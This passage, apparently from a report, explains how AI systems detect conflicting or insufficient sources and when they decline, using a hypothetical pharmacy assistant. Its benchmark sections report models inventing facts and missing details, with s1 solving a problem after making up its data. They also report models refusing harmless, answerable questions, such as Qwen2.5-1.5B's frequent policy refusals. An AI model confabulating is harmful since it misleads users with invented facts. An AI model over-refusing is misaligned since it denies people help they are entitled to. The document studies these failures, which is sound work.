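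The adjustment may not help with consistent errors. If all ten answers fall into one cluster, that cluster has a share of 1 however much the individual probabilities change, so the entropy is still 0. The instability measure might flag these errors if the system used it separately. Vipulanandan and colleagues suggest averaging the measure over each cluster to identify answers that a person should review, but they leave this for future work.

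### The number of model calls

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every question, including easy ones. The table compares the methods for one question with a short answer. The figures assume 20 extra answers for SelfCheckGPT and ten answers for semantic entropy, but a builder can choose fewer.

| Check | Answers generated | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers and a judgement | 2 | one more call to the same model |
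| SelfCheckGPT | 21 | compare each sentence with 20 answers |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | up to 45 pairs, each judged in both directions |
| Miami method | 10 | the same clustering, plus the perturbation calculation |
| Probe with a second model | 1 | the second model reads the answer once |

Entailment models are small, so generating the answers usually takes most of the computation. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes these sampling methods as effective but computationally demanding. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their whole experiment. Of that, $690.45 went to running OpenAI's model with five versions of the prompt, or about 3 cents per question for two answers and a check. Claude Opus 4.5 cost less than 1 cent per question. Models that reason at length before answering have to repeat that reasoning for each answer.

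A trained probe can avoid most of the repetition. Semantic entropy probes, one of the methods in the OpenHalDet comparison, learn to predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.81 for these probes, well above the score for semantic entropy itself. With Qwen3 8B, the probes averaged only 0.65. A pharmacy that uses a commercial model can't use these probes because it can't inspect the model's activations. It could instead make the extra calls only for questions about doses and interactions, where a wrong answer does the most harm, and let the assistant answer storage questions after a single attempt.

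## How can a system tell that its sources conflict or do not contain the answer?

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can expose a guess, but it can't show whether the leaflets support them. Pelzanol's leaflet permits taking it with Ostrivane, but Ostrivane's leaflet warns against the combination. If the assistant relies on whichever leaflet comes first in its input, it may give the same confident "yes" ten times. To catch the conflict, the software has to check the documents as well as the answers.

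### Truth maintenance

Builders of knowledge bases faced conflicting sources long before language models. A knowledge base stores statements in a formal language and derives new ones by rules of logic. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the pharmacy's knowledge base contains both "the combination is safe" and "the combination is not safe". From the first statement, it follows that "the combination is safe or Pelzanol cures baldness", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second statement rules out the first part, so Pelzanol must cure baldness. The same steps would prove any other statement, so one conflict between two leaflets makes every answer useless.

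Truth maintenance limits the damage by recording the reasons for each belief. As McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, recounts, Jon Doyle described the method in a master's thesis at MIT in 1978, which appeared in print the following year. Doyle's truth maintenance system was a separate module that kept track of beliefs for a problem-solving program. For the two leaflets, its records might look like this:

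| | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pelzanol's leaflet is current | assumption |
| B | Ostrivane's leaflet is current | assumption |
| C | The combination is safe | A, and the text of Pelzanol's leaflet |
| D | The combination is not safe | B, and the text of Ostrivane's leaflet |
| E | The customer may take both at bedtime | C, and the bedtime instructions |
| F | Pelzanol belongs at room temperature | a separate storage sheet |

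C and D contradict each other. The module follows the recorded reasons back to A and B and records that the two assumptions can't both hold. Suppose a pharmacist then discovers that the manufacturer has replaced Pelzanol's leaflet. The module retracts A, then C, which depended on A, and then E, which depended on C. It keeps D and F, as well as the record that A and B conflict, so the program won't adopt both assumptions again.

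The records show which assumptions are incompatible, but they don't show which one is false. Here the pharmacist supplied that information.

A language model keeps no such records. If it receives both leaflets, it won't infer from them that Pelzanol cures baldness, but it may follow either leaflet or blend the two, and the reply may contain no sign of the conflict. Requiring a citation for each sentence restores part of what truth maintenance offered. When the manufacturer withdraws a leaflet, the pharmacy can search for past answers that cited it. A citation is weaker than a recorded reason, though, because the model may cite a leaflet that doesn't support the sentence.

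### Conflicts that need different replies

Documents can disagree with one another, as the two leaflets do, or with what the model learned in training. Suppose the model learned from an old web page that Pelzanol belongs in the fridge, but its only document is a leaflet that gives room temperature. Comparing documents won't reveal that conflict.

Documents also disagree for different reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides sets of search results into five categories and specifies a suitable reply for each. The pharmacy examples in the table are invented.

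| Category | Pharmacy example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One document gives "10 April 2018" as the launch date and another gives "April 2018" | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information | One document gives the dose for adults and another the dose for children | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Two studies disagree about whether Pelzanol improves sleep | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
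| Outdated information | The old leaflet allows three capsules a day and the new one allows two | Use the newer figure |
| Misinformation | A web page gives the wrong manufacturer | Ignore the web page |

Cattan and colleagues call answers complementary, rather than conflicting, if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so "yes" and "no" can both be correct. An apparent conflict may also disappear when the reader sees more of the text. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", short search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events. The pharmacy's software should therefore compare whole passages, including the form of the medicine and the age of the patient, before it reports a conflict.

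The researchers collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Two trained annotators labelled every question separately and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Only five questions involved misinformation, too few to support firm conclusions about that category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the models tested, identifying the right category for 65.3% of the questions, compared with 35% for a system that always chose "no conflict".

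The models also answered the questions, and another model judged whether each reply suited the category. The table shows the share of suitable replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning when it received no category, predicted the category before answering, or received the correct category.

| Category | No category | Predicted category | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
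| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Predicting the category helped mainly with conflicting opinions, where the model otherwise tended to present only one view or clearly favour one. It seems to have made responses slightly worse where the sources agreed, perhaps because the model sometimes predicted a conflict that wasn't there. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples, so differences of a few points mean little.

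None of the recommended replies is a refusal. Cattan and colleagues also chose combined answers over clarifying questions, because they wanted one approach that worked for every category. A combined answer is fine for "Who has the biggest airport?", which could refer to land area or passenger numbers, but not for the syrup question, whose answer depends on one child's weight.

### ConflictRAG

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, built a system that looks for conflicts before it writes an answer. It handles each question in these steps:

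1. **Retrieve documents.** The system fetches five documents, which form ten pairs.
2. **Embed them.** A small model computes a 384-number embedding of each document together with the question.
3. **Detect conflicts.** For each pair, the software joins the two embeddings to their difference and their product, which makes 1,536 numbers. A small classifier uses these to predict whether the documents conflict. If its confidence is below 0.7, a language model decides instead.
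4. **Name the type.** Another classifier labels the pair as a factual conflict, a change over time, a difference of opinion or no conflict.
5. **Check against training.** The language model answers the question once without the documents and once with them, and a further prompt asks whether the two answers agree.
6. **Resolve the conflict.** For a factual conflict, the system prefers the most credible document. For a change over time, it prefers the newest. For a difference of opinion, it presents every view.
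7. **Write the answer.** The reply names its sources, mentions the conflict and includes a statement of confidence.

To choose the most credible document, a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the rest. The software calculates how much weight each criterion deserves. If *p*ᵢⱼ is document *i*'s share of the total score on criterion *j*, and there are *m* documents, then

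*E*ⱼ = −(1/ln *m*) Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ,

and the weight of the criterion is proportional to 1 − *E*ⱼ. The documents are then ranked by how close they come to an ideal document with the best score on every criterion.

Suppose two leaflets are scored only on authority and recency. Both score 0.9 for authority, but one scores 0.9 for recency and the other 0.3. The authority shares are equal, so *E* is 1 and authority gets no weight. The recency shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so *E* is 0.81 and recency gets all the weight. The formula gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ, whether or not those criteria predict which document is right. If two leaflets differed only in how specific they were, the formula would rank them on specificity alone.

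People had identified the right source for each of 200 factual conflicts. This method chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that simply picked a source and 53.4% for random choice.

The next table compares the share of correct answers on three sets of questions. All three methods use GPT-4o mini to write the answers.

| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
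|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| One prompt to find and resolve conflicts | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

A single prompt achieved about 70% of ConflictRAG's improvement over ordinary retrieval. The full system scored 5.3–6.1 points higher than the prompt, but this lead may be overstated because the model that graded the answers seemed to give higher scores to ConflictRAG's annotated format. When Wang and colleagues removed the annotations, the lead shrank to 3.1–3.7 points.

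Without the step that names the type of conflict, the system treated every conflict as factual, and correct answers on NQ-Conflict fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. This agrees with Cattan and colleagues' finding that the right reply depends on the type of conflict.

The detector reached an F1 score of 88.7% on NQ-Conflict, where GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts into the documents, and 83.4% on AmbigQA, where the conflicts occur naturally. Its accuracy in naming the type of conflict also fell, from 74.3% to 65.7%. The AmbigQA figures are probably a better guide to what a builder should expect.

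Using the small classifier first reduced the cost of detection from 6.8 to 2.6 cents per question, but accuracy on individual pairs fell from 95.1% to 90.8%. If errors on different pairs were independent, the cheaper version would judge all ten pairs correctly for 38% of questions, compared with 61% for the language model alone. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so these figures are rough. For a question about a child's dose, the greater accuracy seems worth the extra 4 cents.

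### Conflicts among three documents

Checking pairs can't find every conflict, however accurate the classifier is. Suppose the pharmacy's documents contain these statements:

- All Pelzanol capsules contain gelatin.
- Pelzanol Night is a Pelzanol capsule.
- Pelzanol Night contains no gelatin.

Any two of these can be true together. If all Pelzanol capsules contain gelatin and Pelzanol Night contains none, for example, Pelzanol Night might be a tablet. The three can't all be true, but a system that compares two documents at a time would find no contradiction.

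Five documents have 26 subsets of two or more: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set. Ten documents have 1,013. A contradiction within any subset is also a contradiction within the full set, so one check of all five documents would be enough to detect a conflict if it were reliable. Checking the smaller subsets afterwards can help find which documents are responsible.

A truth maintenance system could also trace this contradiction to its three sources if someone had translated the statements into logic. A language model can work from ordinary text, but it may miss a conflict spread over several long documents. A practical compromise is to check the pairs, then ask a model to list every statement in the documents about the ingredient or dose and look for a contradiction in the list. The shorter list might be easier to check, but the model could leave out one of the conflicting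 statements.

### Preferring a source, reporting both or declining

After it finds a conflict, a system can answer from one source, report the disagreement or decline.

Preferring one source makes sense when there is a good reason to trust it more. If a manufacturer issued two versions of a leaflet, the assistant should use the newer one. A newer date is weaker evidence when the documents come from different publishers, since a new blog post may be less reliable than an old leaflet. Majority agreement can also mislead, because five websites may have copied the same mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency score could favour a wrong majority, although removing the score lowered accuracy in choosing sources by only 2.1 points.

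The penalty for an error also matters. ConflictRAG chose the right source in 82.7% of factual conflicts. If that rate held for the pharmacy, and a correct answer earned one point and declining earned none, answering from the preferred source would beat declining only when an error lost less than about 4.8 points. Answering from the preferred source might be acceptable for a question about when Pelzanol went on sale, but not for one about a child's dose.

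Reporting both sides works well when experts disagree, or when the customer can act safely without knowing who is right. It suits the conflict over Pelzanol and Ostrivane because the customer can avoid combining them until a pharmacist has advised. It works poorly when one source is out of date. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a model presented two figures for the number of people who had visited the International Space Station as a disagreement between sources, when one figure was just older.

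Reporting both answers can also be dangerous, because a parent who reads that one leaflet gives 5 ml and another 10 ml still has to choose a dose. If the leaflets are equally current and nothing else shows which is right, the assistant should withhold both figures, explain that the leaflets disagree and refer the parent to a pharmacist.

### Deferring to the documents

When the answers with and without documents disagree, ConflictRAG uses the answer based on the documents. This is sensible if the pharmacy has checked its leaflets and they are newer than the model's training data, but it fails when a document is wrong. If a leaflet misprints "5 mg per kilogram" as "50 mg per kilogram", and the model would have given the correct figure without it, the system detects the disagreement but still gives the parent ten times the correct dose.

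The comparison isn't fully reliable either. On a sample of 100 cases, it found 77% of the conflicts between the documents and what the model had learned in training, and 84% of the conflicts it reported were real. It would also miss a misprinted dose if the model had never learned the correct one or had learned the same error.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, let the model's apparent knowledge influence which answer it gives. Their system, called TCR, calculates three scores:

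- **Topic similarity** measures how closely the document matches the subject of the question.
- **Factual consistency** measures whether the facts fit.
- **Self-answerability** estimates whether the model could answer without the document.

For the first two, the team trained a pair of encoders on facts from the database Wikidata and on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements. The topic encoder learned to place a fact near its contradictions, because they share a subject, while the factual encoder learned to keep them apart. High topic similarity with low factual consistency therefore suggests a conflict. The system turns all three scores into extra input that affects how the model answers.

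The method detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3 on the team's own dataset, versus 71.2 for prompting. Llama 3 8B used the method with one page from Google as its document and answered 54.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the next best method tested.

The models replaced their own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when self-answerability was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest the rule "trust memory" for scores above 0.7. That could protect the parent from the misprinted dose. But a model can be as confident about an outdated fact as about a current one, so the rule could also lead the assistant to ignore a dose that the manufacturer had recently lowered.

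The evidence on whether TCR protects against misleading documents is also unclear. The paper reports a 29.3-point reduction in cases where such a document displaced a correct answer. But in the results table, which labels lower values as better, the relevant measure rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with TCR for Llama 3 8B on one dataset. Either the label or the claim must be wrong, so these results can't show whether the method works against misleading documents.

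A builder can find out which rule suits a product by collecting questions on which the system's answers with and without documents differ, then asking an expert which answer is right. If the leaflets are right in 98% of these disagreements about storage, it is reasonable to defer to them. For doses, the pharmacy could have the system decline whenever the two answers differ, until a pharmacist has checked the leaflet.

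### Sufficient context

Documents may agree and still not contain the answer. For the gelatin question, a relevance check would accept Pelzanol's leaflet just because it mentions gelatin.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test. Documents are sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them, and that information is complete enough for a definite answer. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. The documents would be sufficient if they also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

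The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, it can't show that the documents are true, so a leaflet with a misprinted dose would pass. Documents count as insufficient if they contradict each other or if the question is ambiguous and they don't clarify it.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult examples and then tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 93% of the time when given instructions and one example. Searching the documents for the known correct answer was 81% accurate, but that method can't be used on live questions because it requires having the answer already.

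Suppose the pharmacy adds a check that is right 93% of the time on both answerable and unanswerable questions. In the earlier example, 855 on-subject questions remain after the topic gate, and the leaflets can't answer 95 of them. The check would catch about 88 of those 95 and miss about 7. It would also reject about 53 of the 760 questions that the leaflets can answer.

Retrieval can make models less likely to decline. In a comparison by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable because the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient, often more frequently than they abstained. These models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current ones.

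A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose some correct answers, since the leading models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess could get right. In other cases, the documents supplied one fact the model lacked and the model knew the rest. Models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, for instance by combining facts incorrectly.

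Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence in its answer into one score. The system declined to answer when the score fell below a chosen threshold. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, this method raised the accuracy of the answers it gave by more than 5 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for the smaller Gemma 27B on Musique, another set of questions that require several facts.

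To save computation, this system used a smaller model to judge sufficiency and gave it the documents in sections of about 1,600 tokens. It counted the context as sufficient if any one section was sufficient by itself. It could therefore wrongly judge the context insufficient when the answer depends on facts in different sections, such as a dose per kilogram in one and the strength of the syrup in another. A pharmacy would do better to check each leaflet as a whole.

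### RefusalBench

Sufficiency is a yes-or-no judgement, but a useful reply also explains what is wrong with the evidence. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do both. It started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then used language models to introduce defects into the questions or documents, following 176 instructions that covered six kinds of defect.

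Each defect came in three strengths. A competent model should still answer when the defect is low-strength, but at the other two strengths it should decline and choose the code that matches the reason. The researchers kept an altered question only if every model in a panel approved it. An expert checked 180 examples from each test and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage examples and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

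Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with a single passage, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. The table gives averages across the models tested.

| Defect | Single passage: right reason | Single passage: answered anyway | Several documents: right reason | Several documents: answered anyway |
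|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.7% | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Missing information | 88.1% | 11.5% | 28.7% | 56.9% |
| False premise | 53.2% | 4.3% | 53.3% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguity | 31.4% | 50.1% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
| Wrong level of detail | 7.6% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 52.8% |
| Opinion or prediction requested | 49.5% | 9.5% | 26.1% | 33.3% |

With several documents, the models answered more than half of the questions whose answer was missing and 44% of those with a contradiction. The two tests use different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results give little reason to rely on one check of a large collection to find conflicts that pairwise checks miss.

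Refusal accuracy also understates how often models declined to answer. When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income, models chose the right reason for declining only 7.6% of the time. But they answered only 5.7% of these questions. Usually they said the information was missing, which a user might find adequate. Mistaking a contradiction for missing information does more harm, because the customer wouldn't learn that one of the leaflets contains a warning.

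The test also needs answerable questions, to catch models that refuse too often. With a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than 1 point.

The defects are artificial, and real documents may be unclear in less obvious ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. A pharmacy could still use the method to test its assistant, by deleting the dose from one copy of a leaflet, altering it in another, and checking whether the assistant detects each change.

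### Searching for an answer that isn't there

An assistant that finds no answer in its documents can search again. This helps if the first search missed the right leaflet, but not if no leaflet contains the answer, as with a question about how taking Pelzanol for thirty years affects the kidneys.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects models' responses to answerable and unanswerable questions. They used 1,188 questions, half of each kind. The unanswerable ones asked about something unknown, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. They matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject so that a model couldn't separate the groups by topic. Nine models answered the questions both without access to Wikipedia and with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

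On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The evidence that search makes models in general less likely to decline unanswerable questions is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

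As the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven. It also declined fewer and fewer unanswerable questions, and the cost kept rising.

The content of the search results seems to matter more than the number of searches. Xie and colleagues had a model label each retrieved document as supporting an answer or indicating that the question had none. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when every document indicated that there was none. The researchers didn't assign the documents at random, so the questions in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

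Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicate that the question has no answer. Writers rarely mention what they leave out, so the model usually has to detect that the answer is missing without an explicit statement in the text.

The team tried four remedies on six models. The table shows the averages.

| Remedy | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined |
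|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents stating that the question has no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

Including examples in the prompt increased appropriate declines by 13.2 points and reduced correct answers by 1.8 points. The models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

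Adding documents had a smaller effect. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search tool ranked the new documents too low, or that ordinary Wikipedia articles outnumbered them. A pharmacy has far fewer documents and controls all of them. It could add a line to its Pelzanol file stating that the leaflet does not give the source of the gelatin and that the manufacturer can supply it. The search tool would probably find this line whenever a customer asked about gelatin, and the assistant could then refer the customer to the manufacturer. The pharmacy could write such lines only for gaps it already knew about, for example from earlier customer questions.

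## How well do current systems decline?

Published scores differ on which models are best at declining, partly because benchmarks use the same words for different measurements. A pharmacy choosing a model for its assistant has to know how each score is calculated before comparing them.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program built on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software, then rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a number. Models must answer without documents or search, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another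 model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Every question in the benchmark has an answer, so it tests whether models recognise gaps in their own knowledge, as with the pharmacy's gelatin question. It doesn't test whether they notice a false premise or a missing body weight.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, *a*, which is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. It also reports a hallucination rate, *h*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Wrong answers therefore make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions, and the net score subtracts them from the correct ones:

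net score = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*),

multiplied by 100. This is the penalty rule with *L* = 1, where declining and partially correct answers both earn 0.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in the table are calculated from the formula and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

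| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it lacks an answer it usually guesses, whereas Carbon usually declines. If errors carried no penalty, Fable would be the better choice. Carbon scores higher once each error loses more than about 0.54 points, and at a penalty of 3 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. At the penalty of 99 that suited a child's dose, both would do worse than a system that declined every question.

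Most of the 46 points missing from Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 come from questions that it declined or answered only in part, and wrong answers account for about 9. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless treats the score as evidence that even the best models are far from reliable. The pharmacy could not have used Carbon at release because Google first offered it only to selected cybersecurity defenders.

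### Why the hallucination rate misleads on its own

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original benchmark, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

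The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with Fable's results answers 68 of every hundred questions correctly, answers 22 wrongly and declines 10. If it learned the answers to the 10 it declined, it would have 78 correct and 22 wrong. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because it would answer wrongly every question it didn't get right.

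This quirk also affects Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, a more prominent ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate, 1 − *h*, a weight of 5%. The ten extra correct answers would lower the model's combined score on these two components from 8.4 to 7.8 points. A model that declined everything would get 5 points. Unlike most popular benchmarks, the index gives some credit for declining.

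### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench mixes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer as asked with others that it should answer. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the questions from 20 datasets. For mathematics and science, they took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question, so a model might be asked for a total price without being given any prices.

The main comparison covered GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Performance depended heavily on the dataset. Models declined nearly all the questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

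Two reasoning models showed an average drop of 24% in appropriate declines compared with the ordinary models they were trained from. These were DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, trained from Qwen 2.5 32B. The drop extended to mathematics, which reasoning training is meant to improve. In one example, s1 invented the missing details of a problem and then solved it.

The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of each model after every stage of training, and comparing these copies gives a clue to the cause. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences generally made the models better at declining, except where the context lacked a necessary detail. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them worse at it. This fits TruthRL, where grading answers only as right or wrong almost eliminated declining.

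A system prompt that described when a model should decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them decline many answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In one of the newer runs, the 2026 study of pairwise training, a 14-billion-parameter model still declined only about half of the questions it should have. These results don't show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would perform.

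### Concepts that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 concepts, including scientific and legal terms, festivals and elections. For terms, they blended parts of real words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, they combined common patterns with rarer names, producing "Battle for Wagner". They kept a concept only if it never appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

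Each model was then asked questions such as "Does X exist?", "What does X mean?" and "When was X first introduced?" A reply counted as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer. The table shows each model's hallucination rate on questions about invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
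| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost always recognised an invented term when the question raised the possibility that it was invented, but often supplied a date or place for it when the question assumed the term was real. The beam problems showed the same pattern, so Yang and Wang's suggestion may help here too. An assistant could check whether a medicine exists before answering a question about it.

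The figures for meaning may overstate the problem. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug. The benchmark would count that as a hallucination unless the model presented it as a guess. Dates and places are clearer evidence, because nobody can work them out from the words.

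Models trained for a profession were not consistently safer. Google's MedGemma answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. But SaulLM, a legal model, answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from.

Even an appropriate decline can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined and checked any specific claims the replies made about related subjects. Eleven of the 64 contained false information. A customer who asks about a medicine that doesn't exist might receive a correct "I don't know that medicine" followed by an invented fact about a real one.

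A model that invents facts about a made-up concept such as "entermolecule chemistry" may also invent them about a rare drug, which customers are more likely to ask about. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of declining questions about invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real concepts, and at 0.32 with the rate for common ones.

### The score for declining everything

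A test with only unanswerable questions can't distinguish good judgement from constant caution. On PhantomBench, the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to 867 answerable questions and 213 that are unanswerable because they concern invented people or records, assert an unsupported connection or leave out necessary information. Models must begin every reply by choosing to answer, abstain or make a policy refusal.

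The main score, reliability, is the share of all questions that a model handles correctly, either by giving the right answer or by abstaining when the question is unanswerable. The table shows four of the nine open models tested. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, and the last column applies the penalty rule with *L* = 1.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Reliability | Correct minus wrong |
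|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 415 | 197 | 49 | 57.0% | 4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 383 | 466 | 200 | 31 | 54.0% | −83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 258 | 213 | 312 | 47.2% | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 359 | 695 | 24 | 1 | 35.5% | −336 |

Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues present this result as a warning against testing only on unanswerable questions, and they prefer Qwen3.5-9B. The Reliability metric gives 0 to both a wrong answer and a declined answerable question. Under the penalty rule, which deducts points for errors, Qwen3-8B does better than Qwen3.5-9B once an error loses more than about 0.78 points.

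Those 312 declines were not necessarily all mistakes, either. Meng and colleagues call them unnecessary because the questions had answers, but Qwen3-8B may not have known those answers. Over-abstention in the stricter sense means declining a question the model would have answered correctly. Measuring it requires making the model answer the declined questions too.

A program that declined every question would score 19.7% for reliability, higher than three of the nine models. Policy refusals earn no credit, and one of the three, Qwen2.5-1.5B, labelled 67% of its replies as policy refusals even though most of the questions were harmless.

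The unanswerable questions may also be too easy to recognise. A simple classifier that used only words and word fragments separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "composer" were more typical of the unanswerable set. A model could use the same cues, so a high score doesn't prove that it examined its own knowledge.

The most relevant result for the pharmacy is Qwen3.5-9B's reliability of only 25% on medical questions, compared with 57% overall. A model's average rank is a poor guide to its performance in a particular field. Jackson and colleagues also found that Grok 4 led in health and Claude Opus 4.1 in law.

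### More reasoning and more searching

Results are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models less likely to decline. AbstentionBench suggests that it does, but on the later PhantomBench, GPT-OSS hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. However, at the medium level, the model often ran out of space before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished replies, so the comparison may leave out the questions that were hardest for it.

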